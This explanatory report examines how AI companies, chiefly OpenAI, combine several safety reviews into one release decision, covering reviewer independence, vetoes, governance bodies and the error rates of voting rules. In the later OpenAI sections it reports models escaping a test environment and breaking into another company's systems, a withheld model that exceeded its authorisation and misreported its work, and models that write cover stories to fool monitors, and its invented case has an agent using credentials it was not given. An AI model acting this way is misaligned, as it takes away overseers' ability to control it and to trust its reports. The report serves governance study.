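# How several safety reviews of one AI model are combined into a release decision

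## Who reviews a frontier model before release, and what their verdicts mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and their developers usually put each one through safety reviews before releasing it. Specialists inside the company look for particular dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, and a committee drawn from several departments reads their findings. Outside firms and nonprofits may also run tests, and sometimes a government institute does too. In this report, a reviewer is any person, team or body that judges whether the model is safe enough to release, overall or in one area of risk, and a verdict is a reviewer's conclusion.

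Verdicts on the same model do not always agree, but the final decision-maker must still either release the model or withhold it. To do this, they need a combination rule, a settled way of turning several verdicts into one decision. Which rule makes sense depends on who the reviewers are, what each was trying to find out, and how far their verdicts rest on the same evidence.

### Thresholds and safeguards

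Most verdicts depend on how dangerous the model's abilities are and how well the company has contained them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, describes the usual steps in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). The developer first tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable severe harm. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) is acceptable.

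OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets concrete thresholds, called High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a human once connected to the right equipment. A model at High can still be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI doesn't quantify "sufficiently", so reviewers who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether the safeguards are enough.

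Developers use several safeguards: they filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, run automated classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and limit who can use which functions. Access limits matter a good deal for split outcomes because they let a company offer the same model to some customers and not to others.

Both high and low scores on capability tests can be disputed. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people may later find better tools and prompts. A low score can therefore reflect weak testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, adds that a high score on some tests does not establish that the model has crossed the threshold. The tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous task, and someone has to judge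 how good those stand-ins are.

Alignment, the question of whether a model does what its developers and users intend, fits this scheme less well. An alignment reviewer examines what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, such as whether it deceives people, evades monitoring or takes unauthorised actions. OpenAI has risk tiers for such "loss of control", but describes them as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. An alignment reviewer who objects may have to argue from the behaviour alone that it is bad enough to justify the objection, while a cyber reviewer can often point to a threshold the company set beforehand.

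### The reviewers and their questions

The internal risk-area teams do most of the testing. Companies most commonly cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Each team determines only whether the model has crossed the threshold in its area and, if so, whether the safeguards hold.

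Many companies have a safety committee above the teams, with members from several parts of the business. It reads the teams' reports and considers whether the residual risk is low enough for the planned release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one example. A board committee sits above this level and is further removed from the tests. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, describes one that oversees major model releases. Directors on such a committee mostly judge whether the executives followed the company's policy and reached a sound decision.

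Outside evaluators have a different job. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the outside evaluator Apollo Research, proposes that their job should be to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This is a narrower and easier task than determining whether the model is safe. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" evaluators, with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by mid-October the company had begun to give a METR team such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the terms fall short of what the company had pledged.

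Government testers work for public institutes and answer to officials, not to the developer. They usually focus on public safety and national security. Several countries' AI safety institutes have formed an international network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the role each of the network's ten members played in three published joint testing exercises.

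### Four verdicts, and the power behind them

A reviewer can approve, approve on conditions, block, or find the evidence inconclusive. An approval means the company may release the model as proposed. A reviewer who approves on conditions names a change to the model, its safeguards or the people who get access, and the approval holds only if the company makes that change. The reviewer has rejected the proposed release and approved a different one, so a company that records the verdict only as an approval leaves out the rejection.

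A condition and a block can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's advisory group, for instance, can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions or stronger measures, but none of these options is an outright rejection. A block is a condition the company has yet to meet if the reviewer can name something the company could do to change the verdict, and a block in the full sense if the reviewer knows of no fix.

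Inconclusive verdicts cause the most confusion. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company had not established that Astra possessed them. Such a finding does not determine what the company should do next. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule the threshold out, even without direct evidence. A less cautious company could treat the same finding as an absence of proof and go ahead. The rule for combining reviews should therefore specify how to treat inconclusive verdicts, and this is preferably decided before anyone knows which model it will affect.

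If a reviewer returns "inconclusive" without giving the reason, the decision-maker can't tell whether waiting would help. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have limited what evaluators could learn about a model and demanded results on very short deadlines. More time and access would resolve the uncertainty this causes. The paper also notes that some questions have no reliable method yet, and more time and access would do little to answer those.

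Every verdict also applies only to the exact version of the model, with its safeguards, that the reviewer tested. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an updated version needs to be examined again and that a finding should not carry over automatically to a new setting or group of users. Two reviewers can appear to disagree only because the developer retrained the model between their tests.

The effect of a verdict depends on the reviewer's authority. The final decision-maker may or must consider an advisory verdict, but can set it aside, so "block" from an adviser is a strong recommendation. At OpenAI, for example, the advisory group makes recommendations, executives decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. A reviewer with a veto can stop a release that the other reviewers approve, and the release stays blocked until that reviewer relents or the company changes the model. A veto is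 still a smaller power than the final decision-maker's, because it doesn't allow the reviewer to release a model.

When companies hand out a veto, they can easily overlook whether the release needs the veto-holder's approval or only the absence of an objection. The two rules have the same effect unless the veto-holder's verdict is inconclusive, which blocks the release under the first rule but not the second.

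### Three senses of independence

People mean different things when they call a reviewer independent, and a reviewer can be independent in one sense but completely dependent in another.

The most familiar sense of independence concerns who appoints and pays the reviewer. Internal teams lack this independence, and many outside reviewers largely lack it too. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies choose and pay for their own evaluations, and compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating of its securities could go to another agency. Around a hundred researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would bar evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, evaluators that have other significant business with it, and any payment that depends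 on the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes somewhat further and recommends moving towards payment models that avoid direct financial dependence on the audited company.

In practice, outside evaluators are not always independent of the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Control over publication also affects independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI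 said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

A second sense concerns whether the reviewer had seen the others' conclusions before reaching a verdict. A reviewer who knows that the company's own specialists found nothing may, without being dishonest, look less hard or interpret an ambiguous result more favorably. Kalkar and colleagues draw on forensic science, where laboratories had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions do not protect an examiner from bias. Safety committees read the teams' reports by design, so a committee that agrees with the biology team has checked that team's reasoning but has not supplied a separate finding. Embedded evaluators have access that lets them find more, but it also puts them in daily contact with what the staff already believe.

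If three reviewers run the same questions or work from the same transcripts, a flaw in that material will mislead all three. This is a shared blind spot, a cause that makes several reviewers miss the same danger. Adan and colleagues show that a list of participants can hide how the testing work was divided. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. The records show no model runs by Kenya. Several institutes using one set of metrics and one scoring method do not amount to several separate reviews of the model. Shared assumptions can have a similar effect even when reviewers share no files. Kalkar and colleagues relay a warning that evaluators and company staff move in the same social circles and hold similar views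 about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture".

A reviewer can be financially independent of the developer without adding much new evidence, and the reverse is also possible. A nonprofit that spends only its own money but reruns the developer's test suite adds little, while a salaried company team may add a great deal if it designs its own tests and submits its verdict before reading anyone else's.

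### Same question or different questions

Suppose two reviewers test whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, and one approves the model while the other blocks it. If they tested the same snapshot against the same threshold, at least one of them is wrong, and it makes sense to compare their methods, call in a third reviewer, or take a vote among several. Honest disagreements like this are likely to persist for a while because the field lacks a stable scientific consensus (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

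If a biology reviewer approves a model and a cyber reviewer blocks it, both may be right. The approval is not evidence against the block, because the biology reviewer never looked for cyber dangers. Voting suits reviewers who all try to answer the same question, but on a panel of specialists it would let a model's harmlessness in two areas outweigh a danger in a third.

Job titles don't reliably show which situation a company is in. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps novices, compared with the tools of 2021. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that Google DeepMind sets its first level by the additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Two "biology reviewers", each using a different one of these standards, could reach opposite verdicts while agreeing on the facts.

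The findings of different reviews can also depend on each other. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber ability that can also act alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that contain it, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. A biology approval that relies on monitoring therefore depends on the cyber and alignment findings.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to sell access to a new model that works as an agent. Given a goal, the model writes code, logs in to systems and carries out long tasks with little supervision. Four reviewers report shortly before the launch date.

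| Reviewer | Question | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology team | Does the model give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon? | The help stays below the company's threshold | Approve |
| Cyber team | Could attackers use the model to automate serious attacks, and do the safeguards prevent it? | The model is over the threshold; the safeguards suffice only if access is restricted to vetted customers | Approve on conditions |
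| Alignment team | Does the model keep to what its user has authorised? | In some test runs the model exceeded its authorisation, using credentials that nobody had given it permission to use | Block |
| Outside evaluator | Does the model keep to what its user has authorised? | Too few runs, on an earlier snapshot, to tell either way | Inconclusive |

The company pays all four reviewers and chose the outside evaluator. The biology and cyber teams worked separately and used their own tests. The outside evaluator borrowed some of the alignment team's test environments and had read a summary of that team's early results. The chief executive makes the final decision, and the company never settled whether any of the four reviewers holds a veto.

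Of the four reviewers, two favour some kind of release, one opposes it and one cannot tell. The biology reviewer said yes, and the cyber reviewer said yes with a condition. The other two both reviewed authorisation; one said no and the other said "don't know".

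## How AI companies turn internal reviews into one decision

In the invented case, a chief executive receives four verdicts and has no settled way to combine them. OpenAI has a written procedure for turning test results into a decision, which it published in April 2025 in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the document.

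### From test results to a recommendation

The first step is to decide whether the procedure applies. OpenAI requires it for every frontier model it plans to release, and for agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only its own staff will use them. An existing model has to go through the procedure again if a significant change makes its old reports out of date. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy of it, would be such a change. OpenAI's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes the final decision in doubtful cases. This is one of the few final decisions the group makes, and it matters because a model outside the framework doesn't go through the later steps.

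OpenAI then runs automated tests on the model. For each test, staff choose in advance a score that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. To learn how much a determined attacker could get out of the model, they use its strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. Customers would get a version that does refuse. The verdicts on capabilities and safeguards can therefore concern different versions of the model, and someone has to check that the two verdicts are still compatible.

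The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies or an assessment by outside evaluators. The group considers both the scores and how well the tests were designed. But if every score is below its cutoff, the group may recommend no further action. If the tests are weak, the review could therefore end at this point unless a member of the group doubts them.

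If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It identifies the safeguards against each of these, gives evidence of how well they work, and estimates the risk that remains. It must also note any important limits to the information it is based on.

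The group also considers what other companies' models already make possible. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Under this provision, the group could oppose releasing a model one month and support it the next, even though neither the model nor the tests had changed.

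After reading both reports, the group recommends releasing the model, evaluating it further or strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible, which pushes the group towards setting conditions on a release. In the invented case, such a group could easily adopt the cyber team's condition that only vetted customers get access. The alignment team's block would be harder to handle, because someone would have to name a change that stops the model from using credentials without permission, and there may be no known way to do that. The group could ask for more tests, but if they confirmed the behaviour, the tests would only have postponed the problem.

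Alignment findings also enter the procedure by a less direct route than the others, since none of OpenAI's formal thresholds concerns deception or exceeding one's authorisation as such. When a model reaches High in any area that has a threshold, however, the company requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. The report can rest on several kinds of claim:

- the model isn't able to carry out tasks alone;
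- it applies human values even in unfamiliar situations;
- it reliably understands and follows instructions;
- human or automated oversight would catch harmful actions;
- it lacks the access it would need to do the harm.

OpenAI asks for one or more of these claims to cover each plausible route to severe harm. An alignment team could therefore show that the model ignores instructions, and the group could still find the safeguards sufficient because it trusted the monitoring. That isn't necessarily a mistake, but the group would be answering a different question from the one the alignment team answered, and it should make this clear in its recommendation.

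### Who decides, and who can reverse the decision

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in the "beta" version of its framework to help its executives and directors prepare for safety decisions. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The position of chair is supposed to rotate.

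A divided group therefore sends executives a single recommendation. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decision and reasoning, but its framework does not require the record to include dissenting members' views. An executive could read a recommendation to release the model without learning that the group's only biologist had opposed it. A recorded dissent, which is a written objection kept with the decision, would fix this with little extra work.

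"Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to accept the residual risk and whether to release the model. The group's verdict is advisory to an unusual degree, because leadership can decide without the group's participation, even before it has reached a verdict. The group therefore cannot "filibuster", or hold up a release by never giving its view.

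This also makes it hard to say what would count as bypassing the review. If an executive released a model without waiting for the group, staff might reasonably feel that their work had been ignored, but the framework would have allowed it. An investigator would need to distinguish a breach of the rules from a decision that the rules allow but perhaps shouldn't.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, the head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine-learning department. Executives brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns, but the update doesn't make clear whether the committee could do this alone. The 2025 framework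 lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, but gives the board the power to reverse decisions.

The directors' power to reverse a release is only useful if they hear about a problem in time, and the framework doesn't require executives to wait for them before releasing a model. The delay matters less when a model runs only on OpenAI's servers, because the company can still cut off access, but nobody can recall copies of published weights. Directors also depend heavily on briefings from the executives they are supposed to oversee, although OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams.

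According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an Irish subsidiary provides the company's most capable models in the European Union, and a second board, made up of the subsidiary's directors, oversees the risks for EU purposes. This framework covers much smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does, because a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is enough to count. The same test results could therefore lead to different verdicts under the two documents.

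The legal framework also requires OpenAI to explain in writing why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. This helps when reviewers disagree. For example, if the company releases a model over an objection because it expects monitoring to catch misuse, it can state in advance what kind of monitoring failure would prove the objector right.

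| Body at OpenAI | What it can do about a release | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Review the reports and recommend release, more evidence or stronger safeguards | Leadership appoints it and can decide without it |
| Leadership (the chief executive or a designated person) | Accept the residual risk and release or withhold the model | The board can reverse the decision |
| Safety and Security Committee | Review decisions and demand reports; with the full board, delay a release | It relies largely on executives for information |
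| Board of directors | Reverse a decision or order a different course | It may learn of a dispute only after the release |
| Board of OpenAI Ireland | Oversee systemic risk for EU purposes | The framework doesn't spell out a power to block |

Under these published rules, nobody below the board can stop a release that the chief executive wants. The chief executive also makes the first decision on changes to the rules. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation. Leadership then decides, as it does with any other recommendation.

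The most informative passage in any company's policy is the one on who may release a model over a reviewer's objection. The next thing to check is whether that person also appoints the reviewer. Names such as "safety board" or "advisory group" don't reveal much about arrangements like these.

### What changed in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The company said that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

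OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If everyone starts from the same low estimate, nobody has a reason to object, and a rule for handling objections is never used. OpenAI has since required continuous monitoring when it trains its more capable models. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed, so the company will always be tempted to decide that a given model doesn't need it.

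Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI used the existing thresholds to make its most serious classification so far. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had to work out what "adequate" meant when it already had such a model. Reviewers in this position are judging the safeguards and the standard for them at the same time, and they can easily mistake a disagreement about one for a disagreement about the other.

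OpenAI's specialist teams were changing too, though the company and the press disagree about how. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its central Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the team still existed. The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

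By the company's own account, one manager supervises the leaders of all three areas. That manager is well placed to notice when a cyber finding undermines a biology approval. But the three verdicts are less independent than they would be under separate managers, because one person's view of what counts as good enough can influence all of them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, describes a procedure with more review stages. A model starts in research, inside sealed test environments. It needs a safety review before it moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and another before external deployment. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

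OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During training, it depends mostly on sealed environments and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. After approving a model for internal use, it therefore still has to make much of the case for a public release, even if the model hasn't changed.

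The post is less definite about who conducts these reviews. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group was responsible for reviewing the relevant reports for every covered deployment. "May" could reflect the larger number of reviews, since a group of senior staff can't examine every step in a model's training. It could also mean that the group now sees only what someone chooses to send it. In that case, whoever makes that choice has a good deal of power, because a dispute that never reaches the group can't affect its recommendation.

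Because a blog post doesn't repeal a formal policy, the most cautious reading is that leadership still makes the decision and the board can still reverse it, but the advisory group's role has become less certain.

### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports Jain's explanation that the model was better than earlier ones at avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, but fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on how it told users about the work it had done.

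*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions.

Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying in scope. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a database and the agent finds that it lacks the password. An agent with little persistence gives up, while a more persistent one looks for another way in and may find a password that belongs to someone else. Training that rewards the agent for finishing the job can make it less likely to give up but more likely to go out of scope in this way.

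OpenAI evidently judged the measures separately rather than combining them into one score, in which the improvement in persistence could have made up for the shortfalls. Jain's explanation was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and reporting. This was the right way to treat these results, because extra persistence doesn't help a company whose data an agent has accessed without permission, and it probably makes such an intrusion more likely.

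The two shortfalls also make each other worse. If an agent oversteps its authority but reports its work honestly, the user can notice and undo the damage, but misreporting takes away that chance. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls the combination potentially dangerous. A panel that assigned scope to one reviewer and honesty to another could miss this, because each might find a modest fault that seemed tolerable alone.

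OpenAI's framework allowed a different decision. The company lists lying to the user and trying to escape a container as evidence against the claim that a model follows instructions, but it could have given up that claim and relied on monitoring or restricted access. It must either have considered those protections too weak or applied a stricter standard than the framework's minimum. Jain pointed to the second explanation when he spoke of an "extremely high bar" for models that go to users.

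The decision was also less final than some headlines suggested. Jackson reports that OpenAI will keep using the same base model to build later versions while it works on the faults. In effect, the company set conditions that this snapshot didn't meet but a later one could.

It isn't clear how OpenAI reached the decision. CBS News and Rai both attribute it to the company as a whole, with Jain speaking publicly for it. Neither reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, who made the final decision, or whether any reviewer wanted to go ahead. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model at some commercial cost. Jackson notes that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The case is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI resolves disagreements, because there may have been no disagreement to resolve.

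### When staff disagree with the decision

Many people who know a model well have no formal role in its review, but at OpenAI any employee can raise concerns about possible violations of the *Preparedness Framework* or about how the company applies it. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to correct any violation it confirms. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details.

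This channel suits a complaint that someone skipped a required test. It is less useful to an engineer who accepts that everyone followed the procedure but thinks the remaining risk is too high. An investigator can confirm a violation, but the engineer's objection is a judgment about risk, which the decision-maker should consider alongside the reviewers' verdicts before deciding. A company that wants to hear such objections needs a way for staff to send them to the decision-maker before launch, and preferably a rule that the decision-maker must reply.

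Disagreements of this kind appear to be common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers will find ways to control the models, but others are not convinced and want the companies to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

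The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't give the number of employees who hold each view. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Two dozen sources are enough to show that there is a serious argument, but not that most employees are worried or that the worried ones are right. In their quoted replies, the companies don't dispute that the argument exists. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

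The staff in Mills's report disagree about whether to release future frontier models to the public, whether to reserve them for use inside the company, and whether to train them at all. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A reviewer who blocks a public release may or may not object to internal use, and a decision-maker shouldn't guess. If the company in the invented case withheld its model from customers but gave it to its own engineers, it would put a model that uses credentials without permission close to some of the company's most valuable credentials.

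Researchers have often monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. Mills's sources also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning, or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If this is true, all the reviewers who rely on the written reasoning could miss the same problems, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI now evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour in a model. The reviewers should see those results before they give a verdict, because the results affect how far they can trust the rest of their evidence.

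### Vetoes or one accountable decision-maker

Under OpenAI's procedure, one executive hears advice, makes the decision and answers to a board. Mowshowitz has argued that each safety body should hold a veto instead. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee could then each stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

The main reason to give reviewers a veto is commercial pressure. Jackson notes that companies have a clear financial incentive to have the best model on the market, and that competitors may take advantage of any delay. Executives feel this pressure most directly, and a reviewer with a veto can stop a release without first persuading them, which an adviser would have to do. Vetoes also protect against honest mistakes by the top executive. If three bodies must all consent, a dangerous model is released only if each one misses the danger or chooses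 to accept it.

Vetoes have drawbacks too. People would blame a reviewer for approving a model that caused a disaster, but would rarely notice if the reviewer wrongly blocked a useful one, so a cautious reviewer will tend to block too much. Each additional veto adds another chance of stopping a safe model by mistake. A specialist may also fail to consider the effects of blocking a release, such as leaving customers with an older model that has weaker safeguards.

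Letting several bodies stop a release can also weaken responsibility. Each may examine the release less carefully because it expects the others to catch any problem, and after an accident each can point out that the others approved it too. A single decision-maker can't shift blame as easily, and is also the only person whose job is to consider all the risks together.

A company can partly reconcile these arguments by separating the power to withhold a model from the power to release it. OpenAI's rule against filibustering lets leadership do either without the advisory group. The case for this is strong when an executive needs to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, but much weaker for a release, because a few days' delay seldom hurts anyone. The main exception is an update that fixes a dangerous flaw in a model already in use, but OpenAI already has a fast track for the group to handle urgent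 risks.

A company could therefore let its chief executive decide alone to withhold a model but require the advisory group's consent to release one. The chief executive would still make the final decision and answer for it, and would lose only the power to release a model over the group's objection, which is the power the two sides disagree about.

The effectiveness of such a veto would depend on its holder's job security. If OpenAI's advisory group gained a veto but leadership still appointed its members, a chair who blocked an important launch could expect to be replaced. A group that could only advise might restrain the executives more if the board appointed its members and had to read their objections before the launch.

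One compromise is to let the chief executive overrule a block, but only after writing down the reasons and giving the board's committee time to respond. A mistaken objection would then not hold up a release forever, and the committee would still learn of any objection before it was overruled. Busy directors may defer to the executives, especially on technical questions, but they would be less likely to do so if the reviewer who objected could speak to them directly.

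None of these arrangements would satisfy Jackson. He thinks OpenAI was probably right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but that no private company should make such decisions alone. His reason is that everyone involved works for or governs a business that gains from releasing the model. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. Better internal rules can't remove this conflict of interest, though they can make it harder for one person to act on it.

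In the invented case, the company never decided whether the alignment team has a veto. If the team has one, the model stays unreleased until someone fixes its use of other people's credentials. Otherwise, the chief executive could accept that risk, meet the cyber team's condition and sell the model to vetted customers next week. The teams have already given their verdicts, so the chief executive can hardly choose a rule now without also choosing the result.

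## Choosing a combination rule

The dispute over whether OpenAI's safety bodies should hold vetoes is partly about power and blame, and partly about error rates that can be calculated. Every combination rule lets some unsafe models through and blocks some safe ones. The rates of both errors depend on how often each reviewer is wrong and on whether reviewers tend to be wrong about the same models.

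Two numbers describe a reviewer's accuracy. The detection rate is the chance that the reviewer blocks a model with the danger they look for, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that they block a model without it. Both are needed because a reviewer who blocks every model has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

### Three reviewers with the same question

Suppose three reviewers all test whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. Each has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and their errors are independent. These figures are illustrative, since hardly anyone knows real reviewers' rates.

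Under the single-veto rule, the company releases the model only if all three approve. The chance that all three miss the danger in an unsafe model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. The chance that all three approve a safe model is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the rule blocks 27.1% of safe models.

Under majority rule, a model is released if at least two of the three reviewers approve it. An unsafe model is therefore released if all three miss the danger (0.008) or if exactly one catches it. Each reviewer has a 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 chance of being the only one to catch it, which adds 0.096 across the three. In total, majority rule releases 10.4% of unsafe models. By the same method, it blocks 2.8% of safe models.

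A company could also release the model unless all three reviewers block it.

| Rule | Approvals needed for release | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single veto | 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Majority | 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All must block | 1 of 3 | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| One reviewer alone | 1 of 1 | 20% | 10% |

All of these are k-of-n rules, under which the company releases a model if at least k of its n reviewers approve. If each reviewer approves with probability a, the chance of release is

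$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} a^j (1-a)^{n-j}$$

In the example, a is 0.9 for a safe model and 0.2 for an unsafe one. Raising k always reduces the number of unsafe releases and blocks more safe models.

Of the three rules, only majority rule makes both errors less often than a single reviewer. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a general version of this in 1785. The modern version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), is that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. But the theorem covers only how often the group is right, so it treats releasing a dangerous model and delaying a harmless one as equally bad, which few people would accept.

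### How the costs of mistakes affect the choice

Suppose 1,000 models are reviewed and 50 are unsafe. Compared with majority rule, the single-veto rule stops about 5 more unsafe models and blocks about 231 more safe ones. Before rounding, that is 48 more safe models blocked for each additional unsafe model stopped. The veto is the better rule if releasing an unsafe model is more than 48 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

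For a danger that could kill thousands of people, this condition is easy to meet, because blocking a safe model usually costs the company some weeks of sales and another round of tests. The condition is much harder to meet for a fault that would annoy customers and that the company could fix in an update. The ratio also depends on how common unsafe models are. If only 10 in 1,000 models were unsafe, the ratio would be about 250.

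In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how large a majority a committee should require to accept a project. Majority rule is best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and a project picked at random would on average break even. The committee should require more than a majority if a random project would on average lose money and members approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones. The three reviewers here meet the second of these conditions, since they miss 20% of dangers and raise false alarms on only 10% of safe models.

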